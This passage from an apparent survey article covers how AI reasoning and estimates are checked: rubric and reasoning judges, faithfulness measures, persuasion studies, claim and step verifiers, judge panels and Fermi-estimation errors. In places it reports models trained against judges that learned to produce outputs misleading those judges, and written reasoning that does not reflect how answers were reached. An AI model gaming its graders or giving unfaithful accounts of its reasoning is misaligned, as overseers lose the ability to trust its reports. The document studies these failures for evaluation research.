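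About 90% of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. This imbalance is a likely cause, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it by changing the weights, and they ran each configuration only once. Their panel of three models agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but a flaw that all three models miss would not show up in any of these figures.

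Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found the same pattern within the rubric, where some aspects of quality got worse while the total score rose. They reduced it by ranking answers separately on each aspect, so a long list of facts can't offset errors as easily.

Judges that reason before they score also have weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained with such judges also earned very high scores from a stronger judge by producing outputs that misled it. These outputs also did well on a public benchmark that uses a different model as judge. A second judge is therefore a poor safeguard if the same misleading outputs score well with both.

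A judge model can also choose the better answer for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 identified specific flaws much as human judges did, while the smaller o3-mini often gave vague justifications and missed the actual defect. If a judge model is rewarded only for agreeing with people's choices, it gets the same reward whether its reasons are sound or not. It can therefore learn unsound reasoning, just as a model rewarded only for correct final answers can.

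### Steps that did not produce the answer

A reasoning chain can be faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer, and still be unsound, meaning its steps don't justify the conclusion. The clinic reply would be an example if the model really did multiply the population by the clinic rate. A chain can also be sound but unfaithful, for instance if a model reproduces a city's true figure from its training data and then writes a valid derivation of it.

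*State over Tokens* uses the Catalan numbers, a mathematical sequence, to show why useful steps need not explain anything. A program can compute the number 42 by writing down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 and using them as it goes. The list is necessary for the result but doesn't reveal the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. A reader would then see 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24 and misread every step, although the program would still compute 42 correctly.

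Yu and colleagues found recent evidence that models justify some answers after the fact. On 18 of the 40 tasks, causal importance scores were below 0.1 at the end of training, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning. To check this, they trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where both causal importance and sufficiency had ended below 0.15, these copies did about as well as copies that wrote out their reasoning. On the other tasks, writing it out raised accuracy by about 18 points, so the steps often do matter.

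*RFEval* (2026) tests faithfulness by interfering with a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer stays consistent with the written steps. The average rate of faithfulness ranged from 24% on one type of task to 70% on another. It was lowest where a single error makes the result wrong, apparently because models often corrected the error silently and gave a right answer that didn't follow from their written steps. Reinforcement learning could make faithfulness worse.

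None of these measures would detect the clinic error. If the model needed the written multiplication to get 36,000, its reasoning would score well on causal importance. It would also pass on sufficiency, because a second model could recover the total from the chain alone. An official deciding whether to use the figure needs to know whether the argument is sound, however the model produced it. Faithfulness matters more to someone predicting what the model will do in the next city, because a derivation written around a memorized figure doesn't show how the model will estimate one it hasn't memorized.

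### How readers respond to a written case

Unsound reasoning does most harm when it changes what people believe. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether written rationales change people's judgments about everyday questions, such as where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. They took 100 questions from two common-sense benchmarks, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote a short rationale for each answer and another against it. After reading one or both of an answer's rationales, people rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings in total. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those people gave without rationales in an earlier study.

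| Rationale shown | Right answers, social | Right answers, general | Wrong answers, social | Wrong answers, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Readers rated wrong answers higher, and right answers slightly lower, when the answers came with a supporting rationale. Palta and colleagues suggest that the ratings of right answers fell because arguing for something obvious implies some doubt about it. Without rationales, readers rated right answers about 1.8 or 1.9 points higher than wrong ones on average, depending on the benchmark. With a supporting rationale for each answer, the gap was about 1.0, although the rationales contained no new evidence about the situation. Longer rationales had hardly more effect than short ones.

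These results come from one model's rationales and American raters. On the social questions, the overall effect of supporting rationales fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069). Most adults can answer the questions unaided. People may rely more on a rationale when the subject is unfamiliar, but this experiment didn't test that.

Live conversation has larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics and researched them for about eight hours, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. The AI systems raised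 it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The amount of information seems to explain much of the AI systems' persuasive advantage over humans. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

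People also showed little sign of noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

The AI systems also changed behaviour. In an experiment where people could give away any part of a £1 bonus, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. However, the AI systems' effect on opinion mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again after a median of ten months.

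These experiments measure persuasion, not failure to detect errors. A policy opinion can't be marked right or wrong, and someone who changes it after hearing many facts may have good reason to. Nobody asked the participants to check the claims or paid them to find mistakes. The weak link between inaccuracy and suspicion comes from ratings people gave after the conversation. It also concerns false facts, whereas every fact in the clinic reply is true. Palta and colleagues' raters judged how plausible an answer was, which doesn't require finding the flaw in the argument for it.

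To measure error detection, researchers would have to mix sound arguments with ones whose flaws they already know, then count the flaws readers miss and the sound arguments they reject. Wen and colleagues came closer, because they knew the right answers and paid raters more for correct verdicts. But their raters judged whether answers were right, so a rater who accepted a right answer because of a bad argument counted as correct.

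## What automatic checks of claims and reasoning steps detect

Readers often accept a wrong answer when a fluent argument comes with it, and experts can't review everything a model writes, so developers use programs to check the text. Some programs split a text into claims and look each one up, while others go through a reasoning chain to find the first step that doesn't follow. Both kinds usually use a language model to judge the claims or steps, so someone also has to check those judgements.

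### Looking up claims one at a time

Suppose the clinic reply ends by concluding that "about 36,000 people therefore need it". A claim checker typically works in five stages:

1. It splits the text into atomic claims, here the population, the study's finding and the total.
2. It restores context that a claim lost in the split, so "need it" becomes "need treatment for the condition", with the name of the city added.
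3. It retrieves evidence for each claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or by searching the web.
4. A language model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported or not supported.
5. The program computes a score from the labels.

Min and colleagues define the score of a text y as the share of its claims that the source supports:

f(y) = (1/|A_y|) Σ I[a is supported by C]

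A_y is the set of atomic claims in the text, C is the knowledge source, and I is 1 if C supports claim a and 0 otherwise. If the checker confirms the population and the study but does not find the total in any document, the clinic reply scores 2/3.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, traces the idea of splitting text into small units to Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), who used such units to compare summaries. According to the paper, the score assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. A footballer's biography checked against Wikipedia nearly meets these conditions, but estimates and evidence syntheses often don't.

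Equal weighting lets irrelevant true claims inflate the score. Adding seven true sentences about the city's history to the clinic reply raises its score from 2/3 to 9/10, although the official asked only about the claim that failed the check. Sources can also conflict. If one vitamin D trial finds fewer colds and another finds no effect, the checker's label for "vitamin D prevents colds" may depend on which trial it retrieves.

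The score also measures only precision, the share of stated claims that have support, and not recall, the share of relevant facts that the text includes. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. It can also do so by declining difficult questions, because Min and colleagues average the score only over the prompts that a model answers.

### What claim-checking datasets test

Researchers compare claim checkers by running them on labeled pairs of claims and documents. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) examined how much reasoning these pairs require. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, 30,400 pairs from nine datasets and had it write out its reasoning before deciding whether the document supported the claim. They kept the 24,100 reasoning traces whose verdict matched the dataset's label and sorted them into six patterns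 they had identified by reading 1,000 examples.

Direct matching, in which the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, was by far the most common pattern. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, though about half the cases in one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, needed it. Step-by-step verification was most common in RAGTruth, where it made up only about 0.9% of cases. This pattern covers any claim about a procedure or sequence, so it doesn't necessarily involve a chain of inferences. Rao and Callison-Burch's example is a line from a beef recipe, which the model verified by finding the same instructions in the document.

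The exact proportions are doubtful. The printed count for direct matching, 27,988, is more than the number of traces. It may include cases that the researchers later discarded, or some traces may be counted more than once, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Rao and Callison-Burch also dropped the roughly 21% of cases where GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the label, without analysing why it disagreed, and this could have affected the result. Some of those labels may be wrong. In other cases, the model probably misjudged the claim because matching wasn't enough, and dropping these would make the datasets look easier than they are.

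A correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier on the reasoning traces they had kept and tested it on the claim that water boils at 100C, using a document that gives the boiling point as 212F. A larger checker, MiniCheck-7B, rejected the claim. The small verifier correctly accepted it, but wrote that 100C is equivalent to 100F and, two sentences later, that 100C is 212F. The paper presents this as a successful unit conversion. A filter that checks only verdicts would keep such a trace, although the researchers did check 100 of their training traces by hand.

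The small verifier's mistakes differed by subject. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution, where it rejected a claim because the document didn't state every part explicitly. On claims that required arithmetic, both the small verifier and MiniCheck-7B did little better than chance. In one case, the document gave the figures needed to calculate that Janet makes $18 a day at a farmers' market, but the small verifier miscalculated and rejected the claim. This is a serious weakness for checking estimates, because their totals are usually calculated and don't appear in any document.

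### Finding the first faulty step

Step-level checkers test whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which claim checkers leave out. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, define the task formally. A verifier h receives a problem x and the first ℓ steps of a solution, τ₁ to τ_ℓ. It returns YES if step ℓ is a valid inference from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming that those steps are correct, and NO otherwise. The first faulty step is then

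min{ℓ : h(x, τ₁, …, τ_ℓ) = NO}

In the clinic reply, that is the step from the product to the number of residents who need treatment.

Balcan and colleagues distinguish between accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one. Accepting a bad step is often worse, because later steps build on it, whereas after a wrong rejection the model can try again. But each retry gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad step. Suppose 90% of a model's replies contain the clinic error, and a verifier rejects 80% of those replies and none of the sound ones. If the model retries until the verifier accepts a reply, 64% of the accepted replies will contain the error.

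The definition assumes that an expert could judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps. It doesn't require the steps to make progress towards an answer, so a solution can pass every check without answering the question. A synthesis that leaves out an unfavourable trial could also pass, unless the verifier treats the omission as a fault in the step that draws the conclusion.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024) is a widely used test of whether a verifier can identify the first faulty step in a solution, or report that there is none. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models, to mathematics problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level. The test covers only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. If a solution wrongly finds x = 2, for example, the algebra that follows may be valid but still not help solve the problem.

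Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics supplied the reference answers. Three experts examined each solution, and if they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added one or two more to try to get three to agree. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three experts agreed. The experts hesitated so much over the hard problems that the researchers gave them the official solutions to consult.

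These labels also show how often solutions with correct final answers contain a flawed step. The share was 3.5% for grade-school problems and 51.8% for the hardest of the four problem sets.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 200 responses to recent Olympiad-level problems. The responses came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a verifier can't just compare the final answer with one it remembers. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours labelling the responses' 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or relied on a result that the response hadn't properly justified.

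Hard2Verify scores verifiers separately on labelling every step, judging whole responses and finding the first error. At finding the first error, one specialised verifier scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting almost everything. Both benchmarks have a measure that penalises this, the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is the verifier's accuracy on flawed items and b its accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that accepts everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores zero, although its plain average would be 50%.

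In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran four newer models on both tests in October 2026. The table compares their results with the best results from the original papers. The ProcessBench column gives the harmonic mean, and the Hard2Verify column gives the plain average of a and b for whole responses.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the original paper | 87.9 (o1-mini) | 89.7 (GPT-5) |
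| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 |

The newer models score no higher than the older ones, although AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Different prompts may explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Another team ran GPT-5.4 with Hard2Verify's own prompt, and it scored 85.3 at labelling steps, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. The remaining errors may therefore come less from limited mathematical skill than from mistakes in the reference labels or disagreement about how much justification a step needs.

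Benchmarks differ on when an unjustified step counts as an error. In ProcessBench, an unexplained step is an error only if the gap makes the solution invalid. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues instead mark the first step that isn't justified, even if it is true. They trained one small verifier on their own labels and another on an older set of human labels. The first did better on four benchmarks but 8.1 points worse on ProcessBench. They suspect that the difference in standards explains most of this shortfall, but they haven't tested it.

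### A panel that pools its findings

A panel of models might detect errors that a single verifier misses. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had several models independently read the same reasoning trace and list its defects, giving the step, an explanation, a severity rating and a supporting quotation for each. The system then combined the lists in one of two ways. In "consolidation", one model reread the trace along with all the lists and wrote a final verdict. In "deliberation", the panel members debated their findings under a moderator model that saw the discussion but not the problem or the trace.

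The table uses the harmonic mean to show how well the panels labelled individual steps in Hard2Verify after deliberation. Open models are models that anyone can download.

| Panel | Best member alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 |
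| Three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 82.3 |

The panels helped most when no single member was much better than the rest. The panel scores have margins of error of about three points either way, so the small differences between them mean little. Three runs of one inexpensive model still clearly beat Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 73.7. The three runs cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark, compared with $79.13 for Opus.

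Pooling every defect that any panel member reported produced most of the improvement, because different runs detected different errors. In two of six panels, pooling alone beat deliberation. Majority voting scored roughly 9 to 26 points below deliberation because members rarely flagged exactly the same steps. If three judges each have an independent 60% chance of detecting a flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one detects it, but only a 65% chance that two or more do.

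Pooling verifier runs can also increase false alarms. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a strict version, passing a proof only if eight separate runs all accept it. This worked better than a strong GPT-5.5 baseline on difficult proofs. But if each run had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a sound proof, the rule would reject about 34% of sound proofs.

Wang and colleagues also applied a panel to 1,920 answers to problems from a mathematics competition, and it reported a defect in 372 of the 384 wrong answers and about a third of the right ones. Some of the defects reported in right answers are probably real, but nobody checked them, so we can't tell how many are false alarms. The benchmark scores measure only whether the panel found the right steps, not whether its explanations or severity ratings were correct. There is some indirect evidence that the explanations help. When the model that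 had written the flagged answers tried again, it got 76.2% right with explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% when it saw only which steps the panel had flagged.

### From proofs to estimates

Weak verifiers tend to accept too much, and this probably holds for estimates too. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The human experts caught the gap, but a fairly strong open verifier accepted the step. The clinic reply similarly extends a rate from one group to everyone. This gap is harder to spot because a reader has to know something about who visits clinics, while the gap in the proof can be found from the text alone.

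There is less evidence outside mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested their three-run panel on DeltaBench, a set of long reasoning traces that also includes coding and general reasoning. The panel scored 61.5 and GPT-5.4 alone scored 61.8. The panel had scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify, but the two benchmarks differ in more than subject, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the change of subject. The panel still beat its best member by 5.8 points on DeltaBench, which suggests pooling helps on other material too.

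The labels are the hardest part to apply to estimates, because experts may disagree when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Mathematicians who doubt a step can look for a proof or a counterexample and usually agree in the end, though Zheng and colleagues still had to discard nearly a third of their solutions. Suppose three epidemiologists think that a rate from a neighbouring city is a reasonable substitute and two think it isn't. ProcessBench's procedure would record the step as correct, but if one supporter changed their mind, it would record the step as wrong. If one of the five instead objected only to an earlier step, the researchers would discard the case. A verifier could not learn from any of these outcomes that the assumption is debatable.

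ProcessBench's rule about justification is also hard to apply to estimates. An expert reading a proof can often tell that an unexplained step is true and excuse the missing explanation, but a step in an estimate often can't be judged without its explanation. A lenient verifier will therefore accept the clinic reply, while a strict one will reject even an estimate from a good random sample. Pooling would make the check stricter still, since a panel that reports every member's objections will nearly always report at least one.

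Hard2Verify's strict rule that every step that depends on an error is also wrong would discard useful work. Suppose the clinic reply then multiplies 36,000 patients by $500 each to get a budget of $18 million. An official who thinks the true number of patients is 9,000 can reuse that step and get $4.5 million. A verifier would help the official more by marking the assumption as doubtful and the later steps as valid if the assumption holds. Scores for degrees of support, like those used by You and colleagues, would suit estimates better than a yes or no, but they need reference labels that also record degrees.

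### Checking the judge

Researchers test a judge model's reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of experts who haven't seen the model's verdicts. The comparison has to report agreement on sound and flawed replies separately, because overall agreement can mislead. If 90% of the replies in a test are sound, a judge that accepts every reply will agree with the experts 90% of the time while missing every flawed one. How often the experts agree with one another also matters, because a judge can't be expected to agree with them more often than that.

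A judge also has to be tested on material similar to what it will grade. The small verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on older human labels scored 83.0 on the short solutions in ProcessBench, close to Claude Fable 5.1. When choosing among 16 proofs of an Olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although human graders marked only 30% as correct. If success on short solutions doesn't carry over to Olympiad proofs, success on proofs is weak evidence that a judge can assess a synthesis of medical trials.

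According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), judging whether a final answer is correct and finding faulty steps are different skills that need separate tests. The survey also warns against using the same family of judge models to both train and evaluate a model, since related judges may overlook the same missing premise.

Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

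The study measures independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they carry as much information as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only about 2.5. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly more than the 71.8% of its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02%.

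Judges from different companies shared nearly as many errors as judges from the same company, and writing out their reasoning before answering made the errors slightly more alike. Kohli's reference answers are open to question because the majority view of a hundred people may be a preference rather than a fact. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes. The figure of about two votes may not hold for newer models or long reasoning traces, because the judges included older models such as GPT-4o and the tasks were simple classifications.

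These results fit with those of Wang and colleagues, whose full panel hardly improved on GPT-5.4 alone. Their other panels improved because members missed different errors, and pooling can recover an error only if at least one member notices it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found 26 proofs in their own 200-proof benchmark that all four of the newer models labelled incorrectly. If the models' errors were independent, their individual error rates would imply less than one such proof on average. Some of the 26 reflect the benchmark's conventions, such as marking the last step wrong when a proof stops too early, and some labels may be mistaken. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps marked as unjustified assumptions in the researchers' larger, unfiltered collection and judged 13 of them sound. But Opus 5 is also one of the four models, so its review can't settle whether the labels or the models are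 wrong.

Developers can use disagreement within a panel of judges to decide which cases to send to an expert, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by all the judges moves the panel's average score without causing any disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for contradictions that several models share, such as accepting both a statement and its negation. This can expose some shared errors even when the models agree. But it finds no contradiction if every judge believes that clinic visitors are typical of the city and consistently rejects the opposite claim.

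## Errors in the chain of factors behind an estimate

The clinic reply multiplies two numbers. Many estimates need a longer chain, in which someone breaks the unknown quantity into factors, gives each factor a value, and multiplies or divides. People call this Fermi estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for it. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, illustrate it with the question of how far the sea would rise if all the world's ice melted. With their inputs, the chain runs as follows:

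1. Floating ice hardly raises the sea when it melts, so only ice on land counts, and Antarctica has most of that.
2. The Earth's surface measures 196.9 million square miles and about 30 Antarcticas would cover it, so Antarctica measures about 6.6 million.
3. The ice is 3 miles thick, so its volume is about 20 million cubic miles.
4. The ocean covers 139.7 million square miles. Spread over that area, the ice would raise the sea by 0.14 miles, or about 230 metres.

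The accepted figure is between 65 and 70 metres. Most of the excess comes from the third step, which takes Antarctic ice to be 3 miles thick. Published sources give about 3 miles as the maximum thickness, and the average is roughly 1.3 miles. With the average, the chain gives about 100 metres.

### Where a chain goes wrong

Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, an early Google language model, to write such chains as small programs. When they asked how many punctuation marks a book contains, T5 divided 5,000 sentences by 0.005, an invented figure that it labelled the average number of punctuation marks in a book, and got a million. It should have multiplied the number of sentences by the number of marks in each, as the reference solution does with 5,000 sentences and 3 marks per sentence to get 15,000.

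Another question was how far away the sun would be if the Earth and the moon stood at opposite ends of a school sports oval. T5 multiplied one distance by another, which gives an area. Checking the units would have caught this error, but not a factor that has the right units and describes the wrong thing.

For example, one of the benchmark's own solutions calculates a school's weekly water use by multiplying 516 students by 18 litres a day by 7 days, which gives 65,016 litres. Most schools open five days a week, which would make the total 46,440 litres. If the 18 litres includes water students use at home, the true figure is lower still. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that the facts their annotators supplied are not always accurate.

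Newer models make this kind of mistake in less obvious ways. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had panels of AI models repeat risk studies that human experts had already done. Each panel consisted of five copies of one model, either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, each playing a different security expert. One question asked for the average ransom across successful ransomware attacks. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average among those who pay is $550,000.

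The nine human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five panelists in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. Their multiplication was correct, but it gave the average over all attacks, including those in which nobody pays, and the study was estimating the average among victims who pay. The question's wording allowed either reading and was partly responsible for the error. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that the average covered only victims who pay, all ten AI panelists started within 6% of $550,000.

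The mistake could also lead to double counting, because the wider risk model has a separate step for the chance that a victim pays. If someone enters $165,000 as the ransom and then multiplies by 30% again, the expected ransom per attack falls to $49,500.

The written reasons didn't always reveal the problem. In the Opus panel, the multiplication appeared only in the reasoning traces, while in the explanations meant for readers the panelists described "modest increases" due to AI. One Opus panelist started from the intended figure and answered $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after reading a summary that described one estimate as notably higher than the rest.

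### Anchoring on a number in the prompt

A number that merely appears in the question can also pull an estimate towards itself. Psychologists call this anchoring. To measure it, researchers ask the same question with a high anchor and with a low one, and compare the estimates:

index = (ln E_high − ln E_low) / (ln A_high − ln A_low)

A_high and A_low are the two anchors, and E_high and E_low are the estimates made after seeing them. The index is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates are as far apart as the anchors. People typically score about 0.5.

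Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran this test in autumn 2026 on 50 factual questions. Each anchor was the true value multiplied or divided by 1.5, presented in the prompt as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates after the high anchor were more than twice those after the low one. The larger open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04, so its estimates after the two anchors differed by only about 3%. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved little.

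These results are better evidence about recall than about estimation, because all the questions have recorded answers. A model that can recall the answer can respond without using the anchor. In trial runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini apparently recalled so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for those models.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, compared known and unknown quantities. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120b had a median index of exactly zero. On questions about invented commodities, its index was between 0.90 and 1.01, meaning it returned roughly the anchor. Bose notes that this may be reasonable, since the anchor was the only information available. In most real estimates, the model has some relevant information but not the answer, and Bose did not test such questions.

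*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) is more relevant here because its models had to find errors in a text. When the prompt supplied a number of errors as an anchor, GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed it closely. Two Gemini models hardly changed their counts, but they kept undercounting, so resisting the anchor didn't make them accurate. The earlier *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models can resist anchors when they are confidently wrong and follow them when they are right but unsure.

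The size of the effect also depends heavily on how researchers test for it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment on nine models, varying the question, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, how the prompt introduced it and how the analysis treated outliers. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick versions that show models anchoring like people or not anchoring at all. An official with a rumoured figure in mind would do best to leave it out of the prompt.

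### How the errors combine

Errors in a product multiply. If each of five factors in a chain is twice its true value, the estimate is 2⁵ = 32 times too high.

If each factor is equally likely to be double or half its true value, and the errors are independent, some of them cancel. The final estimate is then off by a factor of 2 in 62.5% of cases, by 8 in about 31% and by 32 in about 6%. The typical error is 2^√5, or about 4.7, because on a logarithmic scale the spread of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. More generally, if the logarithms of the errors have an average correlation of r, the typical error is

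2^√(5(1 + 4r))

This gives 4.7 when r is 0, about 15 when r is 0.5, and 32 when r is 1. Fermi estimation can work with rough inputs because some of the errors cancel. A cause that pushes several factors in the same direction therefore does more harm than independent errors of the same size.

In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, for example, the panels estimated how many criminal groups would be active and how many attacks each group would attempt if the criminals had a very capable AI model. The table gives each panel's median for both quantities, and its last column gives their product.

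| Source | Groups | Attempts per group | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The Opus panel's figures are about 6 and 2 times the human ones, and their product is 13 times as high. Nobody knows the true values, so the human figures may be the wrong ones. Both AI panels named limits on growth, such as law enforcement and market saturation, in all of their final explanations for these questions. They disagreed about how much growth those limits allowed, and their explanations gave no grounds for choosing one figure over the other.

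Errors in a chain can also cancel out, so that wrong factors give a correct estimate. The $18 million budget based on the clinic reply assumed 36,000 patients at $500 each. If the city has 9,000 patients who cost $2,000 each, the true budget is also $18 million. The estimate matches because the patient count is four times too high and the cost per patient is a quarter of the true figure. A test that scores only the final number would mark this reply correct, but an official who used the same chain to hire staff would hire for 36,000 patients instead of 9,000.

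### The Fermi benchmark since 2021

The benchmark that Kalyan and colleagues built in 2021 does score the final number. It contains 928 real questions from websites, quizzes and science competitions, and the researchers reserved 558 of them for testing. If A is the reference answer and A′ the model's answer, the score is

max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(A′/A)| / 3)

An exact answer scores 1, an answer off by a factor of 10 scores 2/3, and one off by a factor of 1,000 or more scores 0. The clinic figure of 36,000 would score 0.80 against a true value of 9,000. T5's estimate of a million punctuation marks scored 0.39, although the model used the wrong operation and one wrong input.

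That was better than most answers at the time. Without supplied facts, T5's best average score was 0.13, lower than the 0.22 scored by answering 1,000 to every question.

*Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with different sets of facts. The model scored 0.52 when given exactly the facts it needed, 0.32 when those facts were mixed with irrelevant ones, and 0.23 when given no facts. Choosing the inputs therefore seems to have been as much of a problem as combining them. However, the model had to write a program, and only 58% of its programs ran when it had no facts. If failed programs scored zero, as in the original benchmark, those that ran averaged about 0.40.

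That is close to what the same model scored when it could answer directly. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) reported best scores of 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.47 for Llama 3 and 0.50 for GPT-4 Turbo. An answer that scores 0.50 is off by a factor of about 32. Some of the improvement since 2021 could come from leakage into training data, because the questions and answers have been online for years.

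The newest results, from November 2026, are for small and medium-sized open models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 of the test questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 12–34% of answers were within a factor of about 3 of the reference answer, and 30–63% were off by more than a factor of 100. Results were somewhat better on 500 Science Olympiad questions, a set that *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses to test stated ranges. None of the models was a leading one, and all ran with extended reasoning switched off, so these error rates don't show how well the best current systems estimate.

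Every model Fortuna and Bertalanič tested overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about 2 million. A typical model would estimate a true value of 1,000 as roughly 10,000, and a true value of 10 billion as less than a billion. This isn't necessarily faulty reasoning, since a middling guess is sensible when one knows little about a quantity. But if the same tendency affects each factor in an estimate, a model will overestimate at every step in a chain of small quantities. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether this happens.

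Asking the same model a question thirty times and averaging the answers on a logarithmic scale reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been equally likely to err in either direction on each question, the error would have fallen by 74–79%. The thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones under the formula Kohli used for panels of judges. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced their disagreement by 93% but left their shared error unchanged. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. An audit flagged only 5.5% of the reference answers as doubtful, so mistakes in those answers explain little of this tendency.

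### How many samples is a model's estimate worth?

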